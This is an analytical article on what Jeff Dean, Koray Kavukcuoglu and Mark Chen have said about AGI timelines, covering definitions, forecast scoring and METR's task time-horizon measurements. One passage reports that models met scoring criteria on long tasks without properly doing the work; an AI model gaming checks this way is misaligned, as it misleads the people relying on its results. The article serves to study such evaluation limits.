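# What Jeff Dean, Koray Kavukcuoglu and Mark Chen have said about when AGI will arrive

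## The three research heads and the kinds of statement they make

Jeff Dean, Koray Kavukcuoglu and Mark Chen have run AI research at Google and OpenAI. Interviewers have asked all three when AI will match people or do research by itself. Journalists quote them on this less often than they quote the companies' chief executives, and the three rarely name a year. Their answers are still worth collecting because research heads work with new models before the public can.

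The most common milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026) gives a typical short definition, a state in which computers "in essence become as smart as humans", but doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds. By "minimal AGI" he means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg thought minimal AGI could arrive in roughly two years and full AGI three to six years after that. The date a person gives for AGI can therefore differ by years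 depending on which definition they use.

### Three careers and a reshuffle at Google

Dean spent 27 years at Google. He and the engineer Sanjay Ghemawat built infrastructure that the company still runs on, and in 2011 he co-founded Google Brain, a research unit in the United States. Google bought DeepMind, a London lab, in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, with DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis as chief executive and Dean as chief scientist. Google's review of that year's research, *2023* (Dean, Hassabis and Manyika, 2023), gives Dean's full title as chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research. He also co-led Gemini, Google's main family of models. On his Google profile page, *Jeffrey Dean*, he describes the leadership part of his work as steering research directions "with many others".

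Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind in its early days, started its deep learning team and rose to chief technology officer. Reuters reported that in 2025 he also became Google's chief AI architect, to get the lab's models into Google's products faster.

On 5 August 2026 Google announced changes to its AI leadership. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a company post by Sundar Pichai and Hassabis, reproduces the two memos sent to staff. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Google DeepMind as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the developer teams. Pichai's memo also announced that Dean was leaving. A Google spokesperson told Axios that Dean's exit and Hassabis's move were not connected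 (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

Kavukcuoglu's role probably changed less than his title did. The Information reported that he had already been running the lab day to day, and Hassabis similarly wrote in his memo that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". So when he made his earlier statements, before August 2026, he already knew the models about as well as anyone at Google.

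Dean left his role as Gemini co-lead and founded Discovery Loop with Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and it aims to automate machine learning, science and engineering. In the launch announcement, which Jacobs and Dean published on the site of the investment firm Radical Ventures, Dean describes the method as automating "the experimental loop". The company will begin with machine learning research and will be its own first customer. Alphabet is a founding investor, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that it will also supply computing power. Dean made his statements up to August 2026 as a Gemini co-lead, and any later ones as a founder whose product is automated research.

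Chen studied mathematics and computer science at MIT, worked for five or six years at a hedge fund and a high-frequency trading firm, and joined OpenAI in 2018, when it was still a small nonprofit. He led the teams that made the image generator DALL-E and the coding model Codex. He is now chief research officer and runs OpenAI's research with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

In Arm's *Tech Unheard Episode 7*, a podcast interview, Chen also explained that OpenAI could predict a model's perplexity (a measure of how well it predicts text) from its scale, but not which abilities a given perplexity would bring. Nobody knew in advance that GPT-2's perplexity would bring coherent paragraphs, or that GPT-3's would let a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. A research head sees results early and can extrapolate a training curve fairly well, but neither is enough to work out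 the year AGI will arrive.

### Forecasts, targets, claims and definitions

What the three have said falls into four kinds of statement. The examples here are invented.

| Kind | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Says that something will probably happen by a stated time | "AI will probably do most accounting work by the end of 2030." |
| Target | Gives a date by which a company intends to build something | "We plan to have an AI accountant ready by June 2030." |
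| Present-tense claim | Says that AI can already do something | "Our system already keeps books better than most accountants." |
| Definitional answer | Disputes or sets the meaning of the milestone | "That depends on what you count as accounting." |

Only forecasts and targets can be checked against a date, by seeing whether the system described exists when the date comes. A present-tense claim must be tested against the day the speaker made it. If it was false then, a better model a year later does not make it true. A definitional answer does not commit the speaker to any timing.

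Some remarks sound like forecasts but give no date. Hassabis wrote in his August memo that AGI felt "close at hand", and it is hard to say in what year that would become false. Kavukcuoglu's memo of the same day, which Axios quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), mentioned delivering the Gemini roadmap "as we progress toward AGI", which is even harder to check. A year before the memos, Hassabis told Wired that he thought DeepMind was on track to create AGI, possibly within five to ten years (Fortune, 2025). That forecast has an end date, though nobody can call it late before 2035.

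A target is weaker evidence of belief than a forecast. Someone who says that something will probably happen by 2030 is claiming better than even odds. A company can announce a date its staff expect to miss, because an ambitious date focuses effort and helps to win budget. It can also choose a date it expects to beat. It has some control over the result too, since it can add people and computing power, or release something smaller and declare the target met. Targets slip even over short periods. Google planned to launch Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 and still had not done so when it announced the reshuffle in August. OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a target, so it shows that OpenAI's leaders do not find the date absurd but gives little indication of the odds they would put on it.

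### Three checks on a quoted date

Before relying on any quoted timeline, a reader needs to know who set the milestone, when the speaker spoke, and whether the headline matches the transcript.

Often the interviewer sets the milestone by describing a level of ability and asking how far off it is, so the guest answers in terms he might never have chosen. Dean gave his forecast about AI working like a junior engineer in reply to such a question. He is therefore less committed to its exact wording than he would be if he had defined the milestone himself.

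A forecast such as "in five years" counts from the day of the conversation, but the page may appear weeks later or have no date. Details in the conversation sometimes show when it took place. Arm's page for the Chen interview is undated, but Chen says OpenAI launched GPT-4o last year. That model came out in 2024, so he was speaking in 2025.

Headlines and summaries tend to drop hedges and add drama. The summary of Sequoia Capital's *Google’s Jeff Dean on the Coming Era of Virtual Engineers* describes the junior-engineer answer as a "bold prediction". Readers can judge whether it was bold from Dean's own words in the transcript.

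### The 50% forecast credited to Dean

*Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI*, an article by Woods on the site PC-Tablet, reports that Dean gave a 50% chance of AGI in the next five years, and cites a recent interview with Wired. The article is undated, so it is unclear when the five years begin. It defines AGI as a system able to do any task a human can, but the definition is in Woods's words, not Dean's. Its two quotations from Dean end with the same sentence, word for word, which is odd for speech.

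I have not found a Wired interview in which Dean says this. The Wired interview with Hassabis does not match, because he gave a range of five to ten years.

Legg did make a forecast with the same numbers. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, in an episode that host Dwarkesh Patel published on 26 October 2023, he said, "I think there's a 50% chance that we have AGI by 2028," which was then five years away. Lifeboat Foundation's report on that episode, *Google AI Chief Says There’s a 50% Chance We’ll Hit AGI*, has the same full headline as Woods's article. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* also calls Legg "Google AI Chief", but other journalists have used that label for Dean, as in The Decoder's *Truly intelligent AI*. The most likely explanation is that a writer saw only the headline and supplied the wrong name, but this is a guess, since Woods mentions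 neither Legg nor Patel and nothing else confirms the link. Until someone produces the Wired interview, the figure does not belong among Dean's forecasts.

Retellings also made Legg's actual forecast sound more certain than it was. The IBTimes UK headline has AGI arriving in five years without qualification, and Losey (2023) put "likely by 2028" in the title of *Shane Legg's Vision*. In the transcript, Legg stresses that it is "just a 50% chance", adds that he would not be surprised if AGI had not arrived by then, and imagines someone telling him in 2029 that he was wrong.

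He has a point about that imagined critic. The Brier score, a common way to score a probability, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so no single outcome can show that it was right or wrong.

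The press also reported that Legg had given the same even odds in 2011. In the blog post that Patel read out, Legg gave a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. The mean of a log-normal distribution is later than its median, the point with even odds on either side. Counting from the date of the post, Legg's 2011 median works out at about 2027. The one-year gap came from paraphrase, not from a change in Legg's view.

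### What research heads stand to gain

Research heads have an interest in making AGI look near, because that makes it easier to recruit staff and to raise the very large sums their companies need. Competition for researchers is fierce. In the months before the reshuffle, Google lost Noam Shazeer, another co-lead of Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. When Dean announced the launch of Discovery Loop, he set out its mission, named its investors and said it was hiring, all within a few short posts. He has also invested elsewhere in the field, and Goldman (2025) counted 37 AI startups that he had backed in two years. Dean would therefore benefit from forecasting that AGI is near, though this doesn't show that he shades his forecasts.

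Research heads also have reasons to say nothing. People remember failed predictions, and they still quote Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, for writing in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Saying that AGI is close may also attract regulators, while saying that it is distant may disappoint investors. Alphabet's shares fell about 4% on the news of the August changes alone, which suggests that investors watch these people closely. Declining the question is often safest, and Dean has at times refused to discuss AGI at all. The statements on record that give a date therefore come disproportionately from times when someone saw a reason to speak.

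Insiders' confidence is also hard to interpret. Chen told Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, that people in finance remain more sceptical about AGI than people in technology, and that "you have to be in the world to really believe in it". Insiders may believe because the evidence inside the labs is persuasive, or because the labs attract people who already believe, and Chen himself says that much of early OpenAI had that mindset. His own history supports the first explanation, since he describes himself as "somewhat of a skeptic" who changed his mind after seeing the models improve. But this is one person's recollection, given years later while he holds a senior post at the company that convinced him.

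## AGI: whether AI already matches people, and what the word means

Dean, Kavukcuoglu and Chen all touched on AGI in interviews between May 2025 and November 2026, but the published accounts don't quote any of them giving a year for its arrival. Dean compared current models with people, Kavukcuoglu said Google has no recipe for AGI, and Chen said he was pretty sure the work would succeed.

### Dean's three comparisons

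Dean gave his fullest answer in The Moonshot Podcast's *Deep Dive*, released on 22 August 2025 by X, Alphabet's laboratory for experimental projects. Astro Teller, who runs X, interviewed him for nearly an hour, and they spent about three minutes near the end on computers that are "smarter" than people. Dean said he steers away from conversations about AGI because people define it so differently, and that the difficulty of the problem varies "by like factors of a trillion" with the definition. He did, however, compare models with people in three ways.

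According to the Indian news site Storyboard18, Dean said that models are already "better than the average person at most tasks" that involve no physical activity. His reason was that "most people are not that good at a random task" if they have never done it before, so he was comparing models with beginners.

Dean said models still fail at a lot of things compared with experts, and that beating the world's best expert at every single task is "a very different definition". Teller also asked how far away AI was from making discoveries faster than people. Dean replied, "We're actually probably already close to that in some domains," and said he expected the number of domains to grow. He mentioned the next "five, 10, 15, 20 years" only as the period over which automated search would help people make progress, and did not say that anything would arrive by the end of it.

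These comparisons can give very different results for the same task, such as drafting a contract between a bakery and a flour supplier. Someone with no legal training will probably write half a page with the price and delivery days, and forget to say what happens if the flour comes late. A current model will easily do better, with several orderly pages that cover late delivery, termination and liability. But a lawyer with 20 years' experience of supply contracts may notice that the liability clause is unenforceable where the bakery trades, or that the exclusivity clause breaks a promise the bakery made to another mill. The model fails when compared with her, though the baker, who isn't a lawyer, can't see the difference.

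The contract has little to do with the pace of discovery. Dean expected the speed-up to come from "automated search and computation", and search works best where a computer can easily check each candidate. In *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), a Latent Space interview, Chen described a similar limit on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and is rewarded for success. He said it advances quickly in mathematics and computer science, where an answer is right or wrong, and struggles in fields like creative writing, where two experts can disagree wildly. A contract is also hard to check, because it may not be tested until the parties have a dispute years later.

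Models don't meet these standards in order, from matching the average person to speeding up discovery. Chen repeated a story about a researcher who told Jakub Pachocki that he seemed to have an army of "really dumb, like gold medalists". Chen attributes much of this unevenness to context. A human colleague knows a great deal about a job that nobody has told the model. The colleague can also apply a lesson from one task to the next, which models still do badly.

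### Whether Dean was right in August 2025

Dean's claims were about the present, so they have to be judged by what AI could do that August. His claim about discovery was fairly safe, because a few new results are enough to support "close" and "some domains". In May 2025 Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests variations of computer programs. It had found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

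The set of domains has grown since, as Dean expected. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results from ten days of November 2026. AI systems helped to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, proofs separating major algebraic complexity classes, and solutions to a series of combinatorial conjectures, some of them from a 16-year-old with her own AI pipeline on a laptop. The list also includes less settled work in physics, namely a candidate framework for quantum gravity and a proposed lattice definition of the Standard Model. People still chose the problems, supplied the first strategies and worked out what the results meant. This is consistent with Dean's claim, since he was talking about speed and never said that AI would work alone.

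His claim about the average person is harder to check, because nobody has a list of all non-physical tasks against which to measure "most". His colleague Shane Legg also seemed to contradict him in a Google DeepMind podcast episode of 11 December 2025, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, saying of minimal AGI, "We're not there yet." Legg said that models spoke about 150 languages but were poor at learning new skills over an extended period, as people must when they start a job. He said they also reasoned unreliably about pictures. For example, a model might not recognise that a blue car looked smaller than a red one because it was further away, and it had trouble counting the lines that meet at one point of a network diagram.

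Dean and Legg can both be right because they were using different standards. Dean was saying that AI beats the typical person at most tasks that person has never tried, which people tend to do badly. Legg requires AI to do all the tasks people can typically do. A model that beats the typical person on 950 tasks out of 1,000 meets Dean's standard, but by Legg's it still has 50 failures to fix.

### Kavukcuoglu on the missing recipe

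Kavukcuoglu has talked more about how to reach AGI than about when. He appeared on Big Technology's *Google DeepMind CTO* (2025) on 20 May 2025, during the week of Google's developer conference. The episode covered the value of "brute scale versus novel techniques" and a new mode called DeepThink, meant to improve the model's reasoning. Its published description mentions no date for AGI. The question of scale versus techniques affects timing, because a lab can extrapolate from its plans for data centres if scale is enough, but no one can schedule the discovery of new techniques if AGI needs them.

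In November 2025 Kavukcuoglu joined Logan Kilpatrick on Google's podcast for an episode subtitled "This Is How We Are Going to Build AGI". Google's summary lists the reception of Gemini 3, the role of benchmarks, and improvements in three areas, which are following instructions, calling other software tools, and working well in more countries and languages. These improvements are sensible priorities for a product team, but they fall far short of a method for building AGI.

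Within weeks Kavukcuoglu said outright that "we do not have… the recipe of how to build AGI", according to Telecomlive's *Google DeepMind CTO Koray Kavukcuoglu on AI capabilities*. He was answering Heikkilä, who interviewed him for the Financial Times about Gemini 3 and progress toward AGI in *An interview with Google DeepMind CTO Koray Kavukcuoglu*. Telecomlive's version then gives the reason, that it is still research, in square brackets, so that part is probably an editor's paraphrase. Telecomlive gives no date, but OODA Loop's *Google’s Koray Kavukcuoglu* places the interview after Gemini 3's release in November 2025 and after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" in response, which puts it in about December.

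Kavukcuoglu admitted this gap just after Gemini 3 had alarmed Google's main rival, when he could easily have boasted. That makes his remark more believable than most statements companies make during a launch. But it is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, because an open research problem can take one year to solve or 30.

Legg sounded more confident that same month. When the podcast's host, Hannah Fry, asked whether he had a clear path to making models more reliable, he replied, "I think we do". He said some weaknesses would need more data of particular kinds and others would need new algorithms. For continual learning, a system might store new information in something like an episodic memory and later train it into the underlying model. He saw no fundamental blockers. Legg was talking about fixing known faults, so this doesn't conflict much with Kavukcuoglu's view, because someone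 can have a plan for every known fault and still not know whether the repaired system would be AGI.

Kavukcuoglu has spoken at least twice since he took over Google DeepMind in August 2026. Jessica Lessin interviewed him on stage in San Francisco for The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*, and one of the advertised subjects was "when autonomous systems will arrive". Autonomy is a different milestone from AGI, since a system can work unattended on one narrow job. On 29 November 2026 he told the Financial Times that Google was back among the leaders in frontier AI. Lee Seung-gu (2026), in the Korean article *구글 딥마인드 수장 “AI 선두권 복귀”…AGI 개발 속도*, reported that the lab also plans to develop AGI faster, but with no date attached.

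### What Chen said over the soup

Latent Space published its interview with Chen on 25 June 2026. The Chinese technology site 36Kr later published a dramatised account of the conversation that presented AGI as something one can feel coming, so the exact words of the original interview matter.

Chen mentioned AGI when Alan asked him whether research still had plenty of easy improvements left or now needed completely new bets. Chen thought there were new bets "but probably not that many", then added, "Hopefully you feel like AGI is coming soon, right?", half in jest, asking his host to agree. He explained that models are getting closer to coming up with innovations on their own, which is one of OpenAI's research goals, so a big human idea is only worth betting on if it produces results before then, and said, "I think the window is small."

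That is the closest Chen came to giving a date. It implies he expects models to take over much of the inventing fairly soon, and people whose job is to allocate computing power presumably act on such beliefs. But a "small" window could last one year or five, and it closes when models can sustain research by themselves, which may happen before or after they match people at everything else.

Alan then asked Chen about the common view that AGI still needs two or three breakthroughs, such as continual learning. "I don't know what I would consider as a breakthrough versus not," Chen said. He added, without giving a date, that there were "many shots on goal" and that he was pretty sure it would work.

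Earlier in the conversation, Alan had given "language models will never get us to AGI" as an example of a popular opinion, and Chen said he fairly strongly disagreed with such opinions. He pointed to scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, and said they have held for almost ten orders of magnitude. That is a good reason to expect better models but a weaker reason to expect AGI at any particular time because, as Chen had told Arm, the scaling curves don't show which abilities are coming. He does seem to expect AGI within his working life, since he jokes that he will open a noodle stand once it is all over.

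### Whether a date for AGI can mean anything

Dean avoids the subject because people mean very different things by AGI, and some of those things are far harder to build than others. A listener learns very little from a prediction like "AGI by 2030" unless they and the speaker agree on what would count as AGI.

Dean's claim about difficulty matters most, as a rough calculation shows. A trillionfold difference is about 40 doublings, so if the resource that limits progress doubled every year, the easiest and hardest versions of AGI would arrive about 40 years apart. Dean was surely exaggerating for effect, but even a thousandfold difference would put the two dates ten years apart.

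Some people tell Legg that AGI is three years away and others say 15 or 20. When he asks them about it, he often finds that they are using different definitions. In some cases, he said, "I actually agree with what they think is going to happen." Fry read him several definitions in circulation, which have little in common. One is a high score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions across many subjects. Another is a machine that trains as a chef and can then cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. That requires a body, whereas Dean left out physical tasks. A third is an AI that can turn $100,000 into a million. Legg objected that a trading program might do that and be unable to do anything else.

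But the argument only works against dates given without a definition of AGI. A speaker can define the term and then predict when AGI in that sense will arrive, as two of Dean's former colleagues have done.

Legg has gone furthest in making his milestone testable. He would first give the AI a large collection of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which testers know how people typically perform. A single failure would disqualify it, so even a system with a 99.9% chance of passing each task, independently of the others, would pass all of 1,000 tasks only about 37% of the time. If the AI passes, a team of people gets a month or two to find any other cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't, and they may look inside the system to find one. If they find none, Legg would say that for most practical purposes minimal AGI is here.

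In December 2025 Legg said minimal AGI could be one year away or five, and guessed "probably about two or so", which pointed to the end of 2027. He held to that forecast on 25 November 2026, when he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Unlike his even odds of 2023, a 65% forecast will get a different Brier score depending on the outcome, about 0.12 if minimal AGI arrives in time and about 0.42 if it doesn't (lower is better).

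Hassabis uses AGI to mean something harder to achieve, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that in October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029, down from three to five years earlier in 2026. He has proposed testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it works out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Very few people who ever lived could pass this test. It would also be awkward to run, because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, and a system might fail only because it had too little training text.

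Legg's forecast is for minimal AGI, the easier milestone, so it makes sense that his date is earlier. But he and Hassabis also disagree about when full AGI will arrive. Legg had earlier put it three to six years after minimal AGI, which would mean roughly 2030 to 2033 if he still thinks so, and Hassabis expects it sooner. Without the definitions, this disagreement about how quickly AI will improve would have looked like one about what "AGI" means.

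Dean is still partly right. Headlines drop definitions as readily as hedges, and the one on Kanchwala's article leaves out the full range of human abilities. Even with a careful definition, someone has to decide what people can "typically" do, and outsiders may not accept that decision if it comes from someone at the company that built the system. Legg expects the arguments to fade rather than end in agreement. He thinks that some years from now, people will find the latest model so generally capable that they will simply call it AGI, and the word will come to mean whatever such models can do. If he is right, the date of AGI will depend partly on when people start using the word that way.

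None of this is a reason to avoid forecasting, and Dean was willing to say how far away an AI junior engineer was.

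## A junior engineer within a year: Jeff Dean's forecast and its result

Dean made the forecast in May 2025 at AI Ascent, a conference held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Bill Coughran, a Sequoia partner who had run much of Google's engineering alongside Dean, interviewed him. During questions afterward, an audience member asked how far away we were from "an AI operating 24/7 at the level of a junior engineer". "Not that far," Dean said. Coughran asked whether he meant six weeks or six years, and Dean answered, "I will claim that's probably possible in the next year-ish."

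The "24/7" was the questioner's phrase, and Dean never said what he thought a junior engineer does. He claimed only that such a system was probably possible, and a lab can show that something is possible long before a customer can rely on it. The deadline for his forecast was around May 2026, or that autumn if "year-ish" is read generously.

People dropped Dean's hedges almost at once. Later in the same session another member of the audience called it "the junior engineer inside a year", and Sequoia Capital wrote in its summary that "we will have" such systems within a year. In July 2026 Diana Hu interviewed Dean for Y Combinator, a company that funds startups. In two Chinese versions of that conversation, Zhang Yaqi's *Google首席科学家Jeff Dean：AI已达初级工程师水平，推理硬件是下一个关键战场* and Roger's *Jeff Dean:AI 創業的 1% 法則*, Hu recalls Dean saying in 2025 that AI was already at junior level. That would have been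 a claim about the present, and it would have been false. Dean had told Coughran on stage that agents could do "some things, but not most things" that people do on a computer.

### What was still missing in May 2025

The last questioner asked Dean what it would take to get there. He said a virtual engineer needed a better sense of many things besides writing code, such as running tests, debugging performance problems and using human engineers' tools. People usually learn these things from more experienced colleagues or by reading a lot of documentation. Dean expected the virtual engineer to be good at reading documentation and trying things out in virtual environments. He didn't know how far that would take it, but thought "pretty far".

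Earlier in the session he had imagined managing a team of 50 virtual agents that would mostly do the right thing but would occasionally need to consult him about a choice. "How do I manage 50 virtual interns?" he asked. "It's going to be complicated." So he was probably thinking of a junior engineer working under supervision, which matters for scoring the forecast.

### An earlier and more cautious forecast

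Dean had already discussed AI that writes code when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and Noam Shazeer, then a fellow co-lead of Gemini. The interview, *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, came out on 12 February 2025, but they probably recorded it in December 2024, since Dean refers to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference held that month, as having taken place "last week". Any period he gave would therefore run from December.

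Patel asked what a researcher's work at Google would be like in the next year or two. Dean described asking a model to explore an idea similar to one in a particular paper, but with a different network design. The model would write the experimental code, and the researcher would look it over and say "run that". Dean thought a lot of progress on this was plausible in "the next year or two years". Patel felt Dean was underselling the prospect of millions of extra workers, and Dean replied, "I just don't like to hype things that aren't done yet."

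This forecast could hardly turn out wrong, because "plausible", "might" and "a lot of progress" each weaken it. Dean was more specific when Patel asked about an explosion of capabilities. He said models of the time could break a problem into five to ten steps and get a ten-step task right perhaps 80% of the time. He wanted them to handle tasks of 100 to 1,000 steps and get those right 90% of the time. Later in the interview he used the same measure to describe what models "two to three generations from now" could do, but he didn't say how long a generation lasts.

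The jump is larger than it sounds. Suppose each step succeeds independently with the same probability *p*. The chance of completing *n* steps in a row is then *p*^*n*. Setting that equal to each of Dean's success rates gives the probability of success that each step needs.

| Steps in the task | Whole task succeeds | Reliability needed per step | Average steps per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 97.8% | 45 |
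| 100 | 90% | 99.89% | 950 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.99% | 9,500 |

A model that is 97.8% reliable per step would finish a 100-step task about 11% of the time and a 1,000-step task almost never. To meet Dean's standard, developers would have to cut the per-step error rate about 21-fold for 100-step tasks and about 210-fold for 1,000-step tasks.

In real work the steps aren't independent. A model that misunderstands the request at step 3 may do the next 97 steps correctly and still produce the wrong program. But a model that tests its own work can find and fix mistakes. If it fixes nine out of ten, it can make ten times as many and still finish the task as often. That is why running tests and debugging, which Dean listed first at AI Ascent, matter so much for long tasks.

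### Dean on an intelligence explosion

Patel asked whether AI that improves AI could make capabilities accelerate past human intelligence. Shazeer said, "Quite possibly." Dean said, "Yeah," and went straight on to his ten steps and 1,000 steps, so it is unclear whether he was agreeing or just starting to talk. Patel later tried again, contrasting a world where AI improves slowly over two decades with one where a feedback loop turns a decent machine learning researcher into a superhuman one between two versions of Gemini. Shazeer joked that he had stopped cleaning his garage because he was waiting for the robots. Dean didn't choose either world, but said that models were getting substantially better with each generation and that this probably wouldn't slow in the next few.

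Dean was more enthusiastic about a loop with people in it. Google's researchers already tried many ideas at small scale and carried the best ones into larger experiments. Dean said it would be "really, really good" if they could do this 100 times faster by "gently steering" an automated search. Some parts would still be slow. Shazeer pointed out that experiments at the largest scale don't speed up, and Dean said that a factory takes three to five months to make a leading-edge chip.

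Dean would also let the system explore ideas for new algorithms, on the condition that people decided which changes went into the core code. He wanted the benefits of a system that can "kind of self-improve with human oversight". This is a sensible safeguard as long as people can understand what they are approving. It gets weaker as the number of proposals grows, because a team that used to review ten changes a week can't give the same attention to 1,000.

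### Dean marks his own forecast

In the Y Combinator interview, Hu asked Dean how his junior-engineer forecast had turned out. Dean said it depended on how you define a junior engineer, but that he had been basically right. According to Zhang, he added that models had become able to do complex tasks sooner than he expected, and that agents were becoming useful outside programming. He thought people hadn't fully noticed that agents could now run for days or weeks on some kinds of problem. In December 2024 he had talked about systems that might go off for ten minutes and come back with a question after five.

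Dean's example of a very long task was rewriting existing software from scratch in another programming language to make it safer or faster. This suits an agent unusually well because the old program shows exactly what the new one must do, and the agent can run both and compare them until they match. Most of a junior engineer's tasks are described much more vaguely.

Hu said that agents often go off track at around the 30th or 40th step. Dean agreed there was a problem, and in Roger's version he said that agents sometimes stop after only about ten interactions with their tools. They do worse when a task differs from those they were trained on. By simple arithmetic, a model that is 97.8% reliable per step has about even odds of getting through 31 steps, which is close to Hu's figure. This may be a coincidence, since one of Dean's steps could contain many uses of a tool.

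Dean recommended two remedies. One is to have several agents try different approaches while another judges which are promising. The other is to write "skills", instructions that teach a model to do a particular kind of work. He and Sanjay Ghemawat had written one for speeding up low-level code, in which the agent measures the current speed, changes the code, measures again and repeats. Google has also written skills for its internal tools, including ones for code review and fetching logs. These cover several of the things Dean had called missing in 2025, and the models learned some of them as a human junior would, from instructions written by senior engineers.

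Dean was hardly neutral, since he was judging his own forecast while co-leading work on one of the models in question. Better evidence comes from people who test models from several companies.

### METR's measurements

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR has people do the tasks first, and emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that a task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. A model with a 27-hour horizon may finish a 27-hour task much sooner. Dean's "days or weeks" referred to how long an agent keeps running, which METR's figure doesn't measure.

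The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. OpenAI's o3, which came out the month before Dean's forecast, reached nearly two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by the spring of 2026, when the forecast came due. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. It also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

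These figures allow a rough check on Dean's step measure, even though METR doesn't count steps. If steps fail independently, the 21-fold cut in error rate needed for Dean's 100 steps makes the time horizon 21 times as long. The horizon METR measures has grown about 27-fold since March 2025, although the tasks changed during that time. That is enough for 100 steps but far short of the 210-fold improvement needed for 1,000, which would take about 11 more months at the horizon's current growth rate.

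A time horizon is an average over widely varying tasks, so it changes when the tasks change. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when METR revised its task set in January 2026. The headline figure is also the task length at which a model fails half the time, and no manager would accept that failure rate from an employee. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives horizons of 16 hours or more at 50% success but only three to four hours at 80%. If failures occurred at a constant rate, the first number would be about three times the second. The actual ratio is higher, probably because some tasks are much harder for models than their length suggests.

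On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes, because the model had met the scoring criteria without properly doing the work. An employer who relied only on automatic tests would have accepted these runs.

METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results count only slightly against Dean's forecast, because companies don't usually ask junior engineers to design evaluations or grade philosophy. They matter more for forecasts about automated research.

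### How much AI-written code still needs a person

Some programmers now write very little code by hand. The developer Simon Willison estimated in April 2026 that he hadn't typed about 95% of the code he produced. He wrote in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* that work that used to take an engineering team three weeks might take three hours, and that the bottleneck had moved to testing. But Willison is a very experienced engineer directing AI agents, so his figure doesn't measure how well they would do without him.

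Code that passes its tests may still be unfit to use. The SWE-bench benchmark measures whether models can fix real problems in public software projects by running each project's tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed, for poor quality or for ignoring the project's conventions. Reviewers send back junior engineers' code for the same reasons, so the rejections don't show that the models were below junior level, only that their code needed review. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

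Dean doesn't seem to disagree. In February 2026 he again talked about "50 AI interns", this time with Latent Space, which listed "crisp specifications" as a new core skill. In July he told Hu that agents do much better when people state clearly what they want, because an agent that has to guess will often guess wrong.

### Two readings and two verdicts

On a loose reading, Dean forecast that AI would be able to do the coding tasks a company gives its junior engineers, with someone senior checking the results, and he was right. If a ticket reported that an online shop was showing Canadian customers the wrong delivery date, an agent in the spring of 2026 could find the faulty code, fix it, run the tests and submit the change, usually in less time than a new graduate would need to find the right file. A 12-hour horizon covers many such jobs, even allowing for the shorter horizon at 80% success.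 Dean probably intended this reading, given his remarks about managing interns.

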